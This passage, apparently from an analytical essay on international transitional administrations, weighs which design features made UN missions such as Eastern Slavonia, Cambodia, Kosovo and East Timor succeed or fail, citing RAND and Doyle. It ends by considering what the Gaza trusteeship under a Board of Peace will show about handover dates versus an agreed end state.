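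The case for an accepted end state rests on the contrast between Eastern Slavonia and Kosovo. Both had strong forces and, at the start, the agreement of the great powers. The parties in Eastern Slavonia knew that Croatia would take over, while those in Kosovo spent years trying to influence a decision that nobody had made. Eastern Slavonia was also much smaller. Founders can address status first, as the negotiators did at Erdut, but they can't make the parties agree on it.

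Trieste never got a governor because the great powers did not agree. RAND credits the major powers with securing the neighbours' cooperation in Eastern Slavonia and East Timor. Diplomats have some influence over whether powerful states agree to help. Doyle describes groups of interested states, called "friends" of the Secretary-General, that coordinate their pressure on the parties. In the Cambodian peace process, China could reassure the Khmer Rouge, and Russia and Vietnam could reassure Hun Sen's government. Members of such groups can also use the UN's name for their own purposes, so Doyle suggests that the UN's representative chair their meetings.

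Of the features designers control, independent means has the best support, because different parts of a single mission can be compared. In Cambodia the UN succeeded with the election, which it ran itself, but not with the ministries. Doyle adds that it could also return refugees without the factions' steady help. It needed that help to disarm their fighters, but each faction at some point had reason to think that cooperating would put it at a disadvantage. The country, the mandate and the great powers were the same for all these tasks. Money can also provide independent means. In Mozambique, the head of the UN mission used an Italian-financed fund to help turn the rebel movement Renamo into a political party.

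Doyle also thinks that a mission's bargaining power is greatest when the parties sign the agreement, and falls as the UN commits money and prestige that it can't risk wasting. This is a reason to have staff and troops ready before the signing. But UN police and administrators were slow to arrive even in East Timor, which RAND counts as a success, so a mission with enough other advantages can succeed despite a late start.

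Military force seems better at keeping the peace than at bringing an administration to an end. RAND's figures for peak troops per thousand inhabitants are 2 in Cambodia, 3 in Namibia, 10 in East Timor, about 20 in Bosnia and Kosovo, and 34 in Eastern Slavonia. Namibia succeeded with few soldiers once South Africa had decided to leave. Bosnia and Kosovo had many soldiers, and large-scale fighting stopped, but the soldiers could not settle the disputes within either population.

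A small territory is probably cheaper to govern and guard, but all three failures were in small territories too. Full governing powers have the most mixed record. They seem to have reduced crime in the Solomon Islands, but Lake and Fariss found no lasting benefit to public services, and the heavy missions in Bosnia and Kosovo did not produce self-sustaining democracies. These powers may be most useful where local institutions have collapsed and a foreign police force or treasury can temporarily replace them.

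The three best-supported features are mostly conditions that designers cannot create, but designers can refuse to start until those conditions are in place. People may die during the delay, however, and the UN could hardly have left Kosovo without a government in June 1999 until everyone agreed on its status. Where waiting is possible, when designers choose to begin may matter more than anything in the mandate.

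*Whose Brother's Keeper?* (2012) proposed three criteria for an international trusteeship: the consent of the local population, broad international approval and participation, and a lack of local institutions able to govern. It concluded that the Palestinian territories did not meet them. Gaza is also the only one of the twelve cases with a fixed handover date but no agreed end state, so it will test which of the two matters more. If the Board of Peace hands over on schedule to a government that both Israelis and Palestinians accept, that will be evidence that dates matter more than this section suggests. If the Security Council has to keep extending the mandate while the parties argue about who should take over, the case for settling the end state first will be stronger.
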